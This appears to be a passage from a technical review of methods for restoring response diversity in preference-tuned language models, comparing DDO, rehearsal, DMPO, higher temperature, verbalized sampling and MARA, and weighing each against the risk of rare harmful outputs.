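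*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDO, a method that compares several good responses directly. It is for models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a website. DDO takes a successful attempt, returns to a decision partway through and has a larger model try other actions from there. It then records which of these also lead to success.

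Training lowers the probability of actions that failed relative to those that succeeded. It also pushes the successful actions toward a more even split than the reference model's. At the default setting, each successful action's target probability is proportional to the square root of its original probability. If two successful actions start at 90% and 10%, their targets are 75% and 25%.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of game-like tasks and one set of online shopping tasks. Coverage in the table is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts, so four different successful strategies in ten attempts score 0.4.

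| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO with DivPO-style pairs, two versions | 67% and 69% | 0.32 and 0.33 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

DivPO-style pairs made almost no difference here, though the method was adapted to unusual tasks. DDO improved both measures, but part of its gain in coverage comes from succeeding more often. Dividing coverage by the success rate gives about 0.53 for DDO, 0.46 for DPO and 0.55 for SFT alone. DDO therefore seems to have kept the SFT model's variety while raising its success rate.

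Negative examples are useful because imitating successful actions teaches a model many ways to succeed, but not which similar actions fail. On the two sets of games, a model that only imitated the successful actions saw over seven times as many training examples as DDO. Its coverage was nearly the same (0.47 compared with 0.50), but it succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 96% for DDO.

DDO needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is impossible after sending an email or making a real purchase. Ko and colleagues found that it made common failures rarer, but they did not look for rare harmful actions.

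### Forward KL and rehearsal

Because forward KL penalises omissions, several groups have used it to preserve variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use it for rehearsal, training a model on problems it can already solve. Before reinforcement learning, they draw several answers from the model to each training problem and set aside the problems it nearly always solves. They then draw one more answer to each of these problems and keep the problem for rehearsal only if that answer is correct.

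Rehearsal stores the model's earlier correct answers and trains the model to keep them likely, which amounts to SFT on those answers. On the other problems, the model trains on the reward alone, with no KL penalty. Models trained with reverse KL or without a penalty later solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. The paper reports that rehearsal improved both pass@1 and pass@k over a standard method in mathematics and database queries. Because rehearsal stores only correct answers, it doesn't train the model to keep its old mistakes likely.

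*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less selective method, called DMPO. For each group of sampled answers, DMPO gives each answer a target weight proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the answer's reward and α is close to 1. It then trains the model's relative preferences among the answers towards those weights. If half of the answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the wrong answers get about 27% of the target weight. A separate reward term trains the model away from wrong answers.

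DMPO raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%. On problems such as finding a short route through many cities, its solutions reached 43.9% of the reference quality, compared with 40.1% for standard training. These results show improved quality, but they are weaker evidence of variety because the DMPO model's entropy was lower than the standard model's.

Reverse KL may also work better than these comparisons suggest if developers calculate the penalty differently. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that the usual penalty treats each token separately, although an early token affects everything that follows. Suppose the first token adds 0.1 to the penalty but leads to 100 more tokens that add 0.05 each. The usual method assigns the first token a penalty of 0.1, while theirs assigns it 5.1. On mathematics problems, their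 method raised pass@16 in the main test with a large model, and kept entropy higher than the usual penalty did.

None of the three papers reports rates of rare harmful responses.

### Raising the temperature

Anyone who controls a model's sampling settings can raise the temperature without retraining. This makes the text less fluent, because the change applies at every token, and even a small rise in the chance of a nonsensical token soon spoils a long response.

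Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member. At temperature 1, it kept naming the doctor Amelia. At 1.4, it produced other names, but one story broke down into invented words and fragments of code. Above about 1.5, nearly all responses were nonsense. Excluding improbable tokens extended the usable temperature range to 1.7 with top-p and to 4 with min-p.

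Raising the temperature works better when a response is a short action, because there is little prose to spoil. In Ko and colleagues' tasks, raising the DPO model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased coverage from 0.31 to 0.39, nearly as high as DDO's. The success rate fell only from 68% to 67%, although they conclude that raising the temperature sacrifices success. DDO's advantage is its higher success rate at any of these temperatures.

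Higher temperatures can also weaken refusals. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model nearly always picks a first token that begins a refusal, and the only alternative, which leads to a harmful answer, has a one-in-a-million chance. At a temperature of 1.5, that chance rises to about one in 10,000. Neither study measured this effect. A developer who raises the temperature should repeat the tests for rare harmful responses at the new setting.

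### Asking for several answers at once

When asked for a list, a model takes its earlier answers into account. If a model compares time to a river in 85% of its responses, there is a 56% chance that at least one of five separate responses will use a different image. A single response that lists five different images must include at least four that aren't rivers.

Verbalized sampling prompts the model for several responses, each with its probability, and a program can then pick one at random. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones it computes. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method along with their account of typicality bias, report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. But an ordinary safety test is unlikely to detect bad responses that occur once in a million.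 If each response in a list of five has a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, the list carries about five times the risk of a single answer. Asking specifically for improbable responses could increase the risk further.

Verbalized sampling may lower the quality of the writing. *PRISM* (2026) compared its own training method with verbalized sampling and four other approaches, using two models and two writing benchmarks. Its method had the highest quality in all four combinations of model and benchmark. It also had higher diversity than the four other approaches in every combination, but not always higher than verbalized sampling, which was apparently at least as varied in at least one combination, though at lower quality.

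Developers can also train a model to list several plausible answers instead of a single best one, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) does by rewarding the whole set. On medical and general questions, its models found correct alternatives that models with ordinary training missed, and used fewer tokens than separate attempts. Models trained to give one answer were still more accurate when only the top answer counted. For a doctor who wants a list of possible diagnoses, the extra alternatives may be worth the lower accuracy.

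*Sample What You Say* (2026) argues that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a stated distribution. If a model is asked to simulate voters who split 70/30, splitting them 50/50 makes its outputs more varied but less accurate.

### Whether prompting can recover what training removed

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their study of Olmo 3 that changes at inference time, meaning when a model is in use, cannot solve the problem alone. Their result is compatible with the gains from verbalized sampling, because they mainly tested switching off written reasoning, which does not ask the model for variety as verbalized sampling does. A model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so training that narrows its response to "Write a story" may leave its response to "List ten unusual plots" much more varied.

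Prompting can therefore recover ideas that a model can still produce but rarely does. It can't recover a view or skill that the model has become worse at producing on request, as happened in Dierking and colleagues' experiments with cultural disagreements. A higher diversity score also doesn't prove that a prompt has recovered many ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues' test of reworded prompts showed.

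A model can also give different users the same list. If it always lists the same five metaphors and a program picks one at random, each metaphor appears in 20% of responses. That is much better than a river appearing in 85% of responses, but a thousand users still share five metaphors. Giving each user's prompt a different starting point, such as a randomly chosen persona or setting, reduces this repetition more than asking for a longer list does.

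A fair test would count the distinct acceptable ideas in the same number of responses from a prompted tuned model and its base model. If the tuned model matches the base model, retraining is unnecessary for that task. If some ideas never appear whatever the prompt, the training data or objective has to change.

### Restoring variety only among acceptable responses

The four-response example shows why it matters which responses a remedy favours. The next table uses the same probabilities and rewards as before to compare the optimum of ordinary preference tuning with those of three remedies, all at β = 0.1. MARA's threshold is 0.7, so only the common and unusual good responses count as acceptable.

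| Response | Ordinary tuning | Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2 | Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | Forward-KL penalty | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, good | 96.3% | 82.8% | 45.4% | 91.5% | 50.0% |
| unusual, good | 3.7% | 16.3% | 32.8% | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| poor | 0.012% | 0.94% | 18.6% | 1.3% | 0.006% |
| harmful | 3 in a trillion | 1.4 in a million | 3.2% | 48 in a million | 1.5 in a trillion |

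Soft Preference Learning at α = 0.2 makes the unusual good response more than four times as likely, but the harmful one about 500,000 times as likely. At α = 1, the harmful response is 32 times as common as in the reference model. If each response were a single token, sampling the ordinary model at a temperature of 2 would give the same result as α = 0.2.

Soft Preference Learning is still a better choice than a stronger KL penalty. Raising β to 0.53 would also give the unusual response a probability of about 16%, but the harmful response would appear 27 times in a million, 19 times as often as with α = 0.2.

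With the forward-KL penalty, a response's probability is instead β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly higher than the best reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. A low reward therefore divides a response's probability by a moderate number instead of shrinking it exponentially. This protects harmful responses far more than useful ones. Rehearsing only correct answers avoids the problem because it doesn't apply the penalty to bad ones.

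MARA makes the two good responses equally likely and halves the probability of the harmful one. It raises the reward of the unusual good response, which takes probability from all the others. The harmful response's reward is below the threshold, so MARA doesn't raise it. Fine-tuning can therefore restore variety without bringing back harmful outputs, as long as something distinguishes them from the unusual good ones.

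MARA therefore depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold were 0.9, the unusual response would fail and remain at 3.7%. At 0.2, the poor response would pass, and a third of all responses would be poor. GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold in their chat experiment at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. This is convenient, but some responses pass even when nothing in the batch is acceptable.

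A mistake by the reward model does even more damage. Suppose it wrongly gives the harmful response 0.8, the same as the unusual good one. Ordinary tuning at β = 0.1 would produce the harmful response about once in 5,400 times. MARA would produce it one time in three, because it gives the largest increases to the rarest responses that pass. A real training run might never sample a response that rare, and so never reward it, but that can't be relied on.

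Developers should therefore check for harm separately rather than rely on the quality score. A response would have to pass both the harm and quality checks before receiving any reward for being unusual. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses a similar rule to train a model that rewrites training examples. A rewrite that changes the task earns zero, however original it is, and only a correct rewrite can earn a bonus for being different from the others.

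At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies a response's probability relative to one without the bonus by 148, so a bonus for originality that is too large could replace one dominant answer with another. MARA avoids this by calculating the reward increase from β and the reference probabilities.

Even a good harm check will sometimes fail, and a method that searches for bad outputs during training, such as RePULSe, could supply it with difficult examples. Developers can also limit the remedy to requests that benefit from variety, such as stories, slogans and contested questions, by giving them a separate objective. Ordinary tuning with a small β suits dangerous requests, which have few acceptable responses besides a refusal, and refusals don't need to vary much. The tests for harmful responses still have to cover both groups, because training on one changes the parameters that the model uses for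 the other.

### Matching the remedy to the task

The choice of method depends on whether the developer can retrain the model, whether a program can check the answers, and how many responses a user will see.

| Task | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| factual question with one right answer | none; use a low temperature and raters who check facts | a confident wrong answer |
| simulating survey respondents | SFT on several thousand real answers | copying abusive answers; too little data can reduce variety |
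| brainstorming with an existing model | a request for a list, with a different starting point for each user | similar lists for everyone |
| fiction from a model the developer can retrain | MARA with a separate harm check | harmful text that passes both checks; repeated plots |
| contested topics | one response that explains several positions | raters who mark it down for length |
| contested topics where each response must take one side | Soft Preference Learning with a moderate α | more frequent harmful responses |
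| hard mathematics or code with a checker | rehearsal of correct answers, then many attempts | lower accuracy on a single attempt |
| tasks with several steps in a simulated environment | DDO | actions that the real world cannot reverse |
| dangerous requests | ordinary tuning, plus a search for rare failures | higher temperatures that weaken refusals |
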